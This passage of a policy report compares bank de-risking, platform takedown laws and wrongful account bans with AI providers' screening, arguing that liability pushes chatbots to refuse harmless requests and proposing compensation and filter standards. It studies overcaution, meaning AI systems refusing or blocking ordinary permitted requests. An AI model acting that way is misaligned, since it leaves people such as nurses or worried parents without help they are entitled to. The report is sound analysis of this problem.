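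British figures are larger but harder to interpret. Banks told the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that they had closed about 343,000 accounts in the 2021–22 financial year, compared with about 45,000 in 2016–17. Many of these closures probably stopped real fraud, for example by shutting accounts that criminals had paid someone to open. Like Anthropic's totals for banned accounts, these totals don't show how many of the customers were innocent.

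Sanctions checks burden people because of their names. A bank has to allow for different spellings of a foreign name, so its software looks for similar names as well as identical ones. People who share a common name with someone on a sanctions list will be flagged repeatedly unless the bank also compares details such as birth dates.

In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report showed a match between his name and one on the US government's sanctions list. TransUnion, the credit agency that produced the report, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages for the false alerts, because nobody else had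 suffered a concrete harm.

Ramirez could sue because credit reporting law requires agencies to take care over accuracy. The case shows that a company can face heavy liability for a false positive if the law provides for it. It also suggests that an American who finds a mistaken flag in an AI provider's internal records might struggle to sue in federal court unless the provider acted on the flag or passed it on.

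### Was liability the reason?

The Treasury concluded that profitability was the main reason for de-risking. Liability could still have caused it by making some customers less profitable. In her *Remarks* at a roundtable on de-risking, Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg (2023) said that a customer's profitability depends partly on the cost of complying with the money-laundering rules.

Suppose a remittance firm brings a bank $5,000 a year in revenue and ordinary checks cost $1,000, so the bank earns $4,000. If supervisors then expect closer monitoring that costs another $6,000, the bank loses $2,000 a year and closes the account. The manager can truthfully say she closed it because it was unprofitable, even though it was profitable until the supervisors' expectations changed.

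Davis Polk criticised the Treasury for playing down this connection. The firm argued that compliance costs and enforcement risk made many such accounts unviable, and that banks followed what they thought examiners wanted, even when official policy was more relaxed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) makes a similar complaint in its title. Both sides have a reason to favour their own explanation, since law firms that advise banks benefit from blaming regulation and the Treasury from blaming business decisions. According to Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking*, officials had sometimes doubted that the closures were a meaningful trend, and banks and the Treasury had long blamed each other.

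Sudden changes in official pressure are a better test of the argument than consultations, because nobody in a consultation can observe what a bank would have done under different rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards on money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), the economists Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found in international payment records that countries added to the list received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent didn't change.

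The result supports the view that official warnings make banks more cautious, but a fall of at most 10% is much smaller than the total collapse some campaigners describe. Payments are only an indirect measure of lost accounts. A small average fall nationally could include severe losses for a few remittance firms, and some of the missing payments may have been criminal.

De-risking can fail to reduce crime if it moves criminals elsewhere. Huang (2023), in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, points out that suspects whom large banks refuse may turn to smaller money-service providers. The large bank reduces its own liability, but the risk of crime may stay the same, and innocent customers in the same group have to move too. Huang adds that some of the harm falls on third parties. For example, banks that reject undocumented immigrants contribute to financial exclusion and poverty in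 the places where those immigrants live.

### Rules against unfair closures

American regulators told banks for years not to drop whole categories of customers. FinCEN said banks should treat money services businesses "on a case-by-case basis". The advice had limited effect, presumably because a bank that followed it could still face a fine if one of those businesses turned out to be laundering money.

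President Trump's executive order of August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (White House, 2025), was more forceful but addressed a different complaint. It forbids denying services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank disfavours for political reasons. It says that government officials had encouraged banks to flag people without specific evidence of a crime if their payments involved terms such as "MAGA" or shops such as Cabela's, which sells hunting equipment. If so, the filter was crude and produced a very large number of false positives.

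This definition doesn't help a remittance firm that a bank drops because checking it costs too much, or an innocent customer whose transfers look like laundering. The order told the Small Business Administration to make its lenders look for wrongly excluded clients and offer to reinstate some of them. This remedy is unusually direct, but the order expressly gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

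Regulators then removed "reputation risk" from their supervision of banks. A rule in effect since 9 June 2026 bars two of them, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Treasury's Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), from criticising a bank because serving a customer might look bad. According to the FDIC (2026), the rule imposes no obligations on banks, so they can still turn customers away. However, Woods Rogers' *“Fair Banking” Executive Order Directs Federal Regulators to Address Debanking* (2025) reports that the OCC can count a bank's record of politicised closures against it when it applies to open a branch or merge.

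In October 2026 the OCC reported on the nine largest national banks it supervises. It reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of documents, and found that all nine banks had policies that may have restricted customers because of their beliefs or lawful business. The affected industries included coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes how JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused commercial services to a conservative retailer, and how employees later altered internal records to remove references to the retailer's politics. Capital One declined to serve groups supporting abortion rights as well as a gun rights organisation.

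Experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives behind the OCC's report. ABA Banking Journal (2025) noted that the agency's preliminary findings did not address whether its own examiners had once pushed banks to avoid certain industries. JPMorgan agreed with the administration that years of scrutiny had made the industry too cautious. That supports the argument that liability and supervision cause over-screening, but it also suits a bank that wants less supervision.

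Money-laundering rules can justify refusing a customer, but the OCC warned that banks could use them as a "pretext". An outsider who sees only a closed account and a reference to compliance can't tell whether compliance was the real reason, a problem the report couldn't resolve. An AI provider's ban for an unspecified "safety" violation is similarly hard to check.

In 2026 FinCEN and the main banking regulators proposed separate changes to the rules on anti-money-laundering programmes, which would reduce the pressure that leads to defensive reporting. The Federal Reserve's version would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In Takáts's model, a lower expected penalty for a single missed transaction gives the bank less reason to report everything. A lower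 penalty could also make some banks careless. Critics of the fair-banking order had already raised a similar fear about weaker safeguards, according to Nelson and Moran's *Executive Order Briefing* (2025).

Europe has relied more on procedure. In guidelines issued in 2023, the European Banking Authority told banks to consider milder measures, such as an account with limited features, before refusing or dropping a customer. Banks should also record their reasons and tell the customer how to complain. So an asylum seeker without ordinary papers could receive wages into a basic account even if the bank won't let him send large sums abroad.

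The United Kingdom changed its rules after the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's account in 2023. He learned more about the bank's reasons only by demanding the data it held on him. For contracts made from 28 April 2026, a bank must normally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before it closes an account, with exceptions where it suspects serious crime. Customers wrongly suspected of money laundering need these protections more than most, but they may therefore get no notice or explanation.

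It is hard to tell whether any of this has reduced wrongful closures. The OCC admitted that it couldn't count all the cases or measure the harm to customers, so it has no baseline for showing a decline. The British notice rule is only a few months old and doesn't cover most existing accounts. Even a drop in total closures would be ambiguous, because banks might have kept more criminals as well as more innocent customers.

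### How far the comparison with AI goes

Takáts's argument applies to the reports AI providers make to the police, but not to their refusals. Pointless reports take up time that investigators need for good ones, whereas a chatbot that refuses many harmless questions can still refuse an attacker just as effectively. Over-refusal is bad for users, but nobody concerned only with preventing attacks has a reason to stop it.

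AI companies don't yet seem to be flooding the police with weak reports. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in a quarter, while banks file millions of reports, and no general law fines the company for each threat it fails to report. A provider can also attach the conversation, which should help police judge whether a threat is serious. This advantage disappears if it sends only a summary or one side of the chat. If a new law punished every missed threat, providers could use an AI model to draft each report in seconds for a few cents. In Takáts's model, no level of fine works well when reporting is that cheap.

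Automated screening is also cheap, which makes wholesale exclusion less likely. Banks dropped remittance firms partly because checking them by hand cost more than their accounts were worth. An AI provider can scan one more user's messages for very little, so it seldom needs to drop an entire group to save on compliance. The exception is when a rule depends on something the provider can't check quickly, as with the nationality rule that led Anthropic to shut off Fable for everyone.

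Losing access to a chatbot is usually less serious than losing a bank account, which can leave a person unable to receive wages or pay rent. A user refused by one AI company can try another right away. But if all the large providers fear the same lawsuits, they may refuse the same questions. Some users would then turn to open-weight models, which they can run without any provider's screening, just as customers refused by large banks turned to smaller services. Attackers could do the same, so the screening would protect the provider better than it protected the public.

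Money laundering supports serious crimes, but a single missed transfer rarely causes a catastrophe, while a single AI answer about a dangerous pathogen might contribute to one. For the few subjects that dangerous, the best threshold could be low enough to block almost everyone who asks, and a rate of wrongful refusals that would be unacceptable at a bank might be justified. Banks' experience is a better guide to ordinary fraud, violent fiction and vague threats, where each miss does limited harm and many people are wrongly flagged.

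## What happened when platforms were made liable for users' posts?

Platforms that risked damages or fines over their users' posts often took down lawful ones, and at least one large site closed a whole section. How much of this the laws caused is less certain, because platforms also delete posts under their own rules. The fullest evidence comes from copyright law. In Germany, researchers have good evidence that hateful posts declined after a new law, but nobody knows how many lawful posts were lost because of it.

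The four laws below all exposed platforms to much greater liability for leaving up a bad post than for removing a good one. Legal scholars expect collateral censorship under these conditions.

| Law | What a platform must do | Cost of leaving a bad post up | Cost of removing a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), 1998 | Remove material promptly after a copyright holder's notice | Damages of up to $150,000 per work | Usually none |
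| Germany's NetzDG, in force from 2018 | Remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint | Fines of up to €50 million for systemic failure | None |
| US FOSTA, 2018 | No set procedure | Prosecution, and lawsuits by trafficking victims | None |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duties from May 2026 | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | $53,088 per violation | None if the platform acts in good faith |

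### Copyright notices

Under the DMCA, a platform avoids damages for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes any material a copyright holder complains about. The user can send a counter-notice to get the material restored. The accusation comes from someone outside the platform, and the platform has to decide whether to believe it.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined whether copyright takedown requests were well founded. With a team of law students, they hand-checked a random sample of 1,826 requests from 108 million in a public archive, all from six months of 2013. They found 28.4% of the requests questionable. In one request in 25, the material clearly wasn't the work the sender claimed to own. For example, a notice about a song by the singer Usher targeted the film "House of Usher".

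The 28.4% figure probably understates the share of questionable requests, because the material had already disappeared in 26% of cases, and the researchers then assumed the sender was right unless something suggested otherwise. But it could overstate how much lawful material was lost, since some senders had merely described their work badly and Google may have turned some requests down.

A critique on a University of Akron blog objects that the sample was small and came from one search engine. The margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the sample's size is not a serious problem. The second objection is stronger, because Google's web search received 99.8% of the requests, and removing a search result hides a page without deleting it. Google also paid for part of the research, though Urban and colleagues say it had no input into the methods or results. In a separate sample of requests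 to Google's image search, 70% were questionable, but one person had sent more than half of them. Without her requests, the figure was 37%.

Other researchers tested how platforms respond to false accusations by submitting some themselves. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) lists several such tests. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous 19th-century essay, long out of copyright, through ten internet providers and then complained about it under another name. Seven took it down. In a similar test with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, a British provider removed it without question, while an American one first asked the complainant to vouch for the claim under penalty of perjury.

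This is cleaner evidence of over-removal, because the researchers knew each claim was false. But it covers only a dozen providers and is about two decades old. The American provider's reply suggests that asking a little more of the accuser can stop a false claim.

Urban and colleagues' interviews with nearly three dozen platforms and notice senders help explain the caution. Some platforms took down doubtful material because they feared that a single lawsuit could ruin the company. But most of the platforms interviewed still received few notices and had people read them. Automatic processing was mainly a response to the flood of automated notices that a few large services received.

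Users rarely challenged removals. Neither of Urban's samples contained a counter-notice. In a 2019 survey by the legal scholar Jon Penney, only 34% of 1,296 people said they would challenge a removal they thought was wrong, and women were less willing than men. A French government survey in 2020 found more challenges, perhaps because its questions covered what people had actually done when a platform blocked an upload. Of the users this had happened to, 58% had challenged the latest decision, and 56% of those had won.

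The French figures give a rough estimate of how many people were affected. A third of French internet users had shared other people's audio or video, and 13% of those had had an upload blocked. Multiplying these percentages by the share of blocked users who challenged the decision and the share of challengers who won gives about 1.4% of internet users, or more than 700,000 people. The number wrongly blocked was probably higher, since 42% of those blocked never challenged the decision. A few challengers may have won only because the copyright holder didn't reply.

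### Germany's hate speech law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove illegal posts. It set fines of up to €50 million for systemic failure, according to the Counter Extremism Project, so a platform wouldn't be fined for each post it missed. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the law.

The most thorough study of the effects of Germany's NetzDG law looks at hate but not wrongful removals. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) collected German tweets containing the word "refugee" and used software to score their toxicity. They compared users who had posted the most toxic tweets before the law with everyone else. After the law took effect, toxicity fell by 19% among the most toxic quarter of users and by about 5% among followers of the far-right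 party AfD.

Attacks on refugees also fell slightly more in towns where the AfD had many Facebook followers. A comparison with 21 other countries suggested that Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than it would otherwise have had. Compared with other platforms and other countries, the regulated platforms gained about 8% more users. Stricter moderation may have brought in people who had stayed away because of abuse.

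The comparison between toxic and non-toxic users can't fully separate the law's effect from that of Twitter's own rules. Twitter began enforcing a stricter policy on hateful conduct in December 2017, two weeks before the German fines became possible, and that change would also have affected the most toxic users most. A University of Mannheim project addresses this by comparing Germany with Austria, where Twitter's rules applied but NetzDG did not. Hateful tweets about migration fell further in Germany. Together, the two studies make a fairly strong case that the law itself reduced hate.

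These studies provide almost no evidence about lawful posts. Jiménez Durán and colleagues could see only the tweets that Twitter hadn't deleted. They found no increase in talk of censorship, but they acknowledge that harm to free speech is harder to measure.

*Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (The Future of Free Speech, 2024) did examine deleted comments, but it has the opposite weakness. Legal experts assessed comments that had disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in three countries. Techdirt's *European Content Removal Laws Are Scrubbing The Internet Of Completely Legal Content* quotes the results.

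| Country | Deleted Facebook comments that were legal | Deleted YouTube comments that were legal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Sweden | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| France | 92.1% | 87.5% |

The Future of Free Speech, a research group that campaigns for free expression, suggests that NetzDG could explain why Germany's figures are the highest. But Sweden's were nearly as high without a law like NetzDG. Platforms forbid a lot of legal content, such as spam and insults, and page owners can set their own rules. If few comments are illegal, nearly all deletions will be of legal ones, whatever the law requires. The study shows that far more was deleted than the law required, but it can't show how much of the excess the law caused.

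Facebook's records make a large effect seem less likely. Platforms generally checked a reported post against their worldwide rules first and considered German law only if the post passed. In the first half of 2018, Facebook received 886 complaints through its NetzDG form, covering 1,704 posts, and removed 362 of those posts. These numbers are low partly because the form was too hard to find. The German authorities later fined Facebook €2 million for this and the resulting undercount. When the German government evaluated the law in 2020, it lacked the data to judge the quality of platforms' decisions.

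### FOSTA and the sites that closed

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed part of websites' immunity under Section 230. Under the law, site operators can be prosecuted if they intend to promote prostitution, and trafficking victims can sue more easily. Unlike the DMCA, FOSTA offers no procedure that a site can follow to protect itself from liability.

Two days after the Senate passed the bill, Craigslist closed its entire US personals section, including ads from people who only wanted a date. The company said it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. Like the banks that dropped remittance firms, Craigslist found it cheaper to lose a whole class of customers than to assess each one.

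Sex workers lost more, because they had used websites to check clients before meeting them. Fight for the Future (2025), a digital rights group, cites a 2022 survey by the sex workers' organisation COYOTE RI in which 39% of respondents reported more physical and sexual assault after the law, and 11% said it had forced them to work on the street. Among those with disabilities, 21% had moved to the street. That change is worse for someone who can't easily stand outside for hours or run from a violent client.

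Larger surveys exist, but they share the same weaknesses. Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Deplatforming Sex Workers* describes a survey of 440 sex workers and interviews with 40. Hacking//Hustling's *Erased* (2020) covered 98 people who worked online and 38 who mostly worked on the street. Sex workers designed and ran it, which probably helped them reach people who would not talk to a government researcher. But those who had suffered most may also have been most eager to respond, and none of these surveys has a comparison group that the law didn't affect.

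The timing also makes FOSTA's effects hard to isolate. The FBI seized Backpage, the main site for such ads, five days before the president signed FOSTA, and prosecutors relied on older laws. A worker who lost her income when Backpage disappeared did not lose it because of FOSTA, but *Erased* studied both events together. The *SAFE SEX Workers Study Act*, from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, proposes a national study because none had been done.

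Selling sex is illegal in most of the United States, so not everyone would call these workers false positives. But the law's supporters presented it as a measure against trafficking, and adults who chose the work were not its intended targets. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that by March 2021 federal prosecutors had charged the law's new crime in only one case.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

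The newest of the four laws covers intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated fakes. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that a platform must remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026 and immediately sent warning letters to several platforms, according to the National Law Review.

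According to Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, a single complaint is enough to catch a platform if it shows that someone made a valid removal request and the image is still up. The FTC (2026) launched a complaint site for people whose removal requests a platform ignored or who found no way to make one. Its announcement mentions nothing similar for people whose lawful posts a platform removed.

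Suppose a post earns a platform one cent in advertising, and the FTC penalises only one failure in a thousand. Leaving up an illegal image then costs the platform about $53 on average, so it gains by removing any post when the chance that the request is valid is above about 1 in 5,000. Checking the request would lose money too, since a minute of a reviewer's time costs far more than a cent.

For actual intimate images, such a low threshold may be reasonable. Victims suffer badly every hour an image stays up, and most people lose little when a platform takes down one picture by mistake. But people may use the form against other material, as they have used copyright notices. In one study on the Stanford list, 66% of nearly 10,000 requests to Google about Israeli websites had nothing to do with copyright. Most of these came from one person and concerned damage to a reputation.

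The law also has no equivalent of the DMCA's counter-notice. Six months after enforcement began, there appears to be no good study of how many removals were wrong, and one will be hard to do without a public archive of requests.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts

Mistaken removals affect some groups of users more than others. The best-documented example comes from May 2021, when Israel and Hamas fought. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, later commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation. BSR reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user, and had missed more harmful content in Hebrew.

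Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its systems flagged far more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the fighting. BSR suspected that the classifier made more mistakes with Palestinian Arabic and that posts went to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. On the worst days, cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number.

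One error resembles the sanctions matches that trouble bank customers. A worker at a Meta contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. As a result, Instagram and Facebook hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results, although people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest places in Islam.

Each wrongful removal also gave the user a strike, which stayed unless the user appealed and could make later posts harder to find. A journalist too busy to appeal during the fighting could lose part of her audience for weeks without knowing why.

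BSR attributed the higher detection rate for Arabic largely to policies that Meta had built around its legal duties concerning designated terrorist organisations. BSR also said, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that the effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users came from Meta's reading of those duties as well as from error. It recommended that Meta fund public research into what the law required. Meta refused and said it would rely on its own lawyers.

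BSR published no error rates because Meta's internal data weren't good enough to support them. It also didn't know how much content in each language was harmful, so higher removal rates for Arabic would not have proved bias by themselves. BSR based its conclusion on individual cases and interviews as well as the figures.

Meta (2025) says it has fully carried out 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. Since November 2024, it has sent Arabic posts to moderators who are likely to understand the dialect. Meta "expects" this to reduce errors but gives no measurement. It has dropped a plan to give users more specific reasons for strikes in the few areas where its explanations are still vague.

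### Moderation in four other languages

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, looked for similar problems in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Its report *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) draws on interviews and a survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

| Language | Users who said a platform had removed or restricted their content |
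|---|---|
| Tamil | 58% |
| Quechua | 42% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41% |
| Kiswahili | 22% |

These figures are not false positive rates, because some of the posts probably broke the rules and people don't always know what happened to a post. There was also no comparison group of English speakers. About 82% of the Tamil users worried about hate speech and about 78% worried about removals, so the respondents didn't simply want less moderation.

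The interviews with moderators are more revealing because they show how mistakes happen. Moderators said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift with an hour's break. Tunisians reviewed posts from the Gulf in a dialect they knew less well, and Kenyans reviewed most of the Kiswahili posts from Tanzania. Former Quechua moderators worked from rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, with terms that sometimes made no sense in Quechua.

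Harmful posts got through for the same reasons. Some users wrote in Quechua instead of Spanish because they found that platforms often didn't moderate Quechua at all.

Better software would need better examples of how people write. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in these four languages, and found systemic problems beyond a shortage of data. Elswah and colleagues report that local researchers have built collections of text in particular dialects but often feel that technology companies ignore them.

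### Dialect and disability

Early tests of hate speech classifiers found large gaps in error rates between dialects of English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on collections of tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. The classifier trained on one widely used collection wrongly flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with about 9% of those in white-aligned English. The bias came partly from the labels. People were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English.

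Ben Hutchinson and colleagues at Google found a similar problem with disability in 2020. They tested Perspective, a Google tool that scores the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. "I am a tall person" scored 0.03, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. Comments about mental illness in the data used to train such tools often mentioned gun violence, homelessness or drug addiction, which may explain the high score. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used Perspective to measure hate in Germany, though they got similar results with other measures.

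Both tests are out of date, because companies have since replaced or retrained this kind of software. The newer tests of AI systems by Kim and colleagues and by Yildirim found gaps in some systems and no clear gap in others. The large social networks don't publish error rates by dialect or disability, so it is unknown whether they have fixed their own classifiers.

### A father's photographs

On a Friday night in February 2021, during the pandemic, a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's penis was swollen and painful. Kashmir Hill, who reported the story in The New York Times in August 2022, calls him only Mark. A nurse arranged a video appointment for the next morning and asked the parents to send photographs first. They took some with Mark's phone, and the doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics, which cured it.

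Mark's phone automatically copied his pictures to Google's servers. Two days later, Google disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal. The photographs were new, so a database of known images could not have caught them. Google used a classifier that detects abuse in new images, and a human reviewer agreed with the result.

He lost his email, his contacts and the photographs of his son's first years. Google was also his mobile provider, so he lost his phone number and couldn't receive security codes for other accounts. He appealed and explained the infection. Google rejected the appeal within days and gave no reason.

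Google had also reported Mark. San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages, photographs and videos. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" but couldn't tell him so, because Mark's phone number and email no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December. He sent Google the police report and appealed again, without success. A lawsuit would have cost about $7,000, so he decided against it.

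The police saw everything and cleared him, but Google stood by its decision. Its reviewer had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought was probably a private moment he had filmed of his wife and son. Someone who already suspected him could take an innocent family video as more evidence.

Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had a nearly identical experience after a paediatrician asked for photographs. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, and two cases are too few to show how many of those were mistakes. But they do show that a mistake can remain uncorrected after human review, an appeal and a police finding of innocence.

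### Meta's bans in 2025

In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that one or two of every ten removals in the previous month might have been mistakes. Meta was removing millions of posts each day, so it may have been making hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day. It announced that it would stop searching automatically for less serious violations, and later reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half in one quarter. The law had not changed, so much of the earlier over-removal must have been Meta's own choice, made under pressure from politicians, advertisers and the press.

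Meta kept its automatic systems for the most serious categories, including terrorism and child sexual exploitation. In the summer of 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that the company had wrongly banned them for child exploitation. More than 100 people contacted the BBC about wrongful bans, and over 27,000 signed a petition. Three men told the BBC that the accusation had caused them great distress. One had lost over ten years of messages and photographs.

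Meta restored the three men's accounts after the BBC contacted its press office. It admitted that a technical error had suspended some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts. A petition can't show whether there was one, because some signatories may have deserved their bans. The reinstatements do show that Meta could recognise these mistakes once someone reviewed the cases, and that contact from a journalist was more effective for these men than the appeals process.

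### What carries over to chatbots

A platform can restore a deleted post, and its author usually knows what is missing, but a chatbot's refusal leaves nothing to restore. If a nurse asks a chatbot about a poison during a shift and gets no answer, an apology the next day doesn't help her patient. Her colleagues don't see the refusal either, whereas a journalist's followers may notice that posts are missing.

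Because chats are private, researchers also can't build a public archive like the one Urban and colleagues used unless users agree to share their conversations. But refusals are easier to study than removals in one way, because anyone can test a chatbot by sending it something they know is harmless, as Bits of Freedom did with Dutch internet providers. Most of the evidence about AI refusals comes from tests like this. The method doesn't work for bans and police reports, which depend on a person's history and which researchers have good reason not to provoke.

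The copyright evidence applies least to AI misuse screening, because it mostly concerns false accusations by outsiders. Outsiders can't see a private chat, so they rarely have anything to report, and the AI provider has to find misuse itself. FOSTA is a better guide to what open-ended liability might do. A provider that can't tell which steps would protect it may drop a whole subject, as Craigslist dropped personal ads after Congress passed FOSTA.

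Mark's case applies almost unchanged to chatbots. Parents already show them pictures of rashes and swellings, and AI providers report to the same clearing house as Google does. A chatbot provider's reviewer can see more context, because a parent asking for advice types the explanation next to the picture, whereas Google's reviewer saw the photographs without the nurse's request. This protects the parent only if the reviewer reads the explanation before closing the account.

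## Which rules would reduce wrongful flags or shift their cost?

Making providers pay for wrongful flags would correct their incentives most directly. This would work better for bans and police reports, which leave a record, than for refusals, which often leave users with nothing they can prove. Appeals help people who know about a mistake and have time to fight it. Better testing and milder first responses can also help the many users who never complain.

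### Making providers pay for wrongful flags

Suppose a provider must compensate a wrongly blocked user for a share ω of what the answer was worth. Blocking a legitimate request then costs the provider (β + ω)*B*, which is the revenue it loses plus the compensation. It gains by blocking when

*p* > (β + ω)*B* / ((β + ω)*B* + λ*H*)

This is the best threshold for society when β + ω = λ. In the earlier example, the provider earned $5 from an answer worth $20 and paid for all the harm it missed. To meet the condition, it would have to owe the user $15 for each wrongful block, which would raise its blocking threshold from a risk of 1 in 400,000 to about 1 in 100,000. A user who isn't charged the $5 for a blocked answer loses $15, so the right rule here is to compensate her in full. Unlike a cut in the provider's liability for misuse, this rule takes nothing from the victims of attacks.

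Users would find these claims hard to prove. The user has to show that her request was legitimate, which depends on what she meant to do with the answer. She also has to show how much an answer she never saw would have been worth, although she may have found the same facts elsewhere ten minutes later. Hardly anyone will sue over $15. If only one user in a hundred claimed, the award would have to be $1,500 to give the provider the same incentive, and some people would then provoke refusals for the money.

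Wrongful bans and reports are easier to compensate because they leave evidence of harm, such as dates, lost files and legal bills. A law could set a fixed payment for each day of a wrongful ban, much as European airlines owe passengers fixed sums for long delays. But if the provider owed the money whenever it reversed a ban, it would have a reason to reverse fewer, so someone else has to decide which bans were wrongful.

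Fiala and Husovec (2018) tested such an arrangement in a laboratory, with participants playing content creators and online providers. A creator could take a removal to an independent body for a fee, and the outcome determined which side paid for the process. Providers removed less lawful material and made more accurate decisions, largely because creators took the initiative to complain. However, an arbitrator who has to judge whether a man was joking about a rifle lacks the experimenters' knowledge of which removals are wrong.

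American copyright law lets people sue anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes copyright, but this remedy has mostly failed. Grimmelmann and Zhang explain that courts have excused senders of takedown notices who sincerely believed their claims, however unreasonable the belief. A right to sue AI providers over mistaken reports to the police would be just as weak if sincerity were a complete defence. But without any such defence, a provider might hesitate to report a real threat. Requiring reasonable grounds for the belief would be a sensible compromise.

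Courts are more used to compensating people for false statements than for answers they never received. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that liability can force companies to make their AI more accurate. He cites Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who sued Google after its AI summary falsely called him a sex offender. A user whom a provider wrongly reports to the police as a would-be killer suffers a similar harm, although defamation law often protects people who report crimes in good faith.

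Governments could instead pay providers to answer more requests, or order them to. Grimmelmann and Zhang point out that the right subsidy depends on the value of the content, the harm it does and the platform's revenue, all of which are hard for a regulator to estimate. An order to carry everything requires less information, but it also restores harmful material and can make a service so unprofitable that it closes. If the order covers only lawful material, as the fair-banking rules cover only customers' lawful business, the provider still has to work out which requests are lawful, which is already the difficulty with questions about pathogens.

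### A written standard of care

According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, several American states have considered offering a safe harbour to companies that follow risk management practices such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

A clear standard removes the provider's incentive to be too cautious. In the earlier example of an uncertain court, the provider gained from a stricter threshold mainly because it reduced the chance of losing a lawsuit. If the law guaranteed that a provider using the best threshold would owe nothing, any extra strictness would only reduce its revenue. Honest users and the provider would both gain, but people hurt by attacks that a compliant filter missed would lose out and need compensation from another source.

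A statute may also work better than having judges compare a company with its competitors. Huang warns that when courts base the standard of care on industry practice, firms that take slightly more care than necessary as a precaution can push the standard above the level that is best for everyone.

However, a standard can cause over-screening if it lists only precautions against misuse. NIST's framework describes a process for managing risks but doesn't limit how many honest users a filter may block. Legislators could add a limit. For example, a provider might keep its protection only if its filter caught at least 95% of test attacks and wrongly flagged no more than 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests. With 100 million conversations, that would allow about 10,000 wrongful flags, a tenth as many as the filter in the first worked example produced. A provider could no longer protect itself from liability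 by lowering its threshold, because it would then exceed the limit on wrongful flags.

Regulators may not know which limits are achievable. If they demand too much, no filter will qualify and providers will go back to guessing what a jury wants. An average across all requests can also hide refusals of the people who most need protection. A provider could meet the limit while refusing every virologist, as long as it answered every request for a recipe. The law would have to set limits for each subject. It would also have to count people whom a broad rule blocks on purpose, since Anthropic's definition of a false positive excludes them.

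The size of the penalty matters as well as the standard. In the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the law professor Martin Husovec praises the EU's Digital Services Act for holding companies accountable for their own lack of diligence without treating them as accessories to everything their users do. Under that approach, a provider that failed to staff its review team would pay a fine for understaffing instead of damages for a massacre. It would still have a reason to hire reviewers, but much less reason to block everyone who mentions a gun.

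### Notice, reasons and appeals

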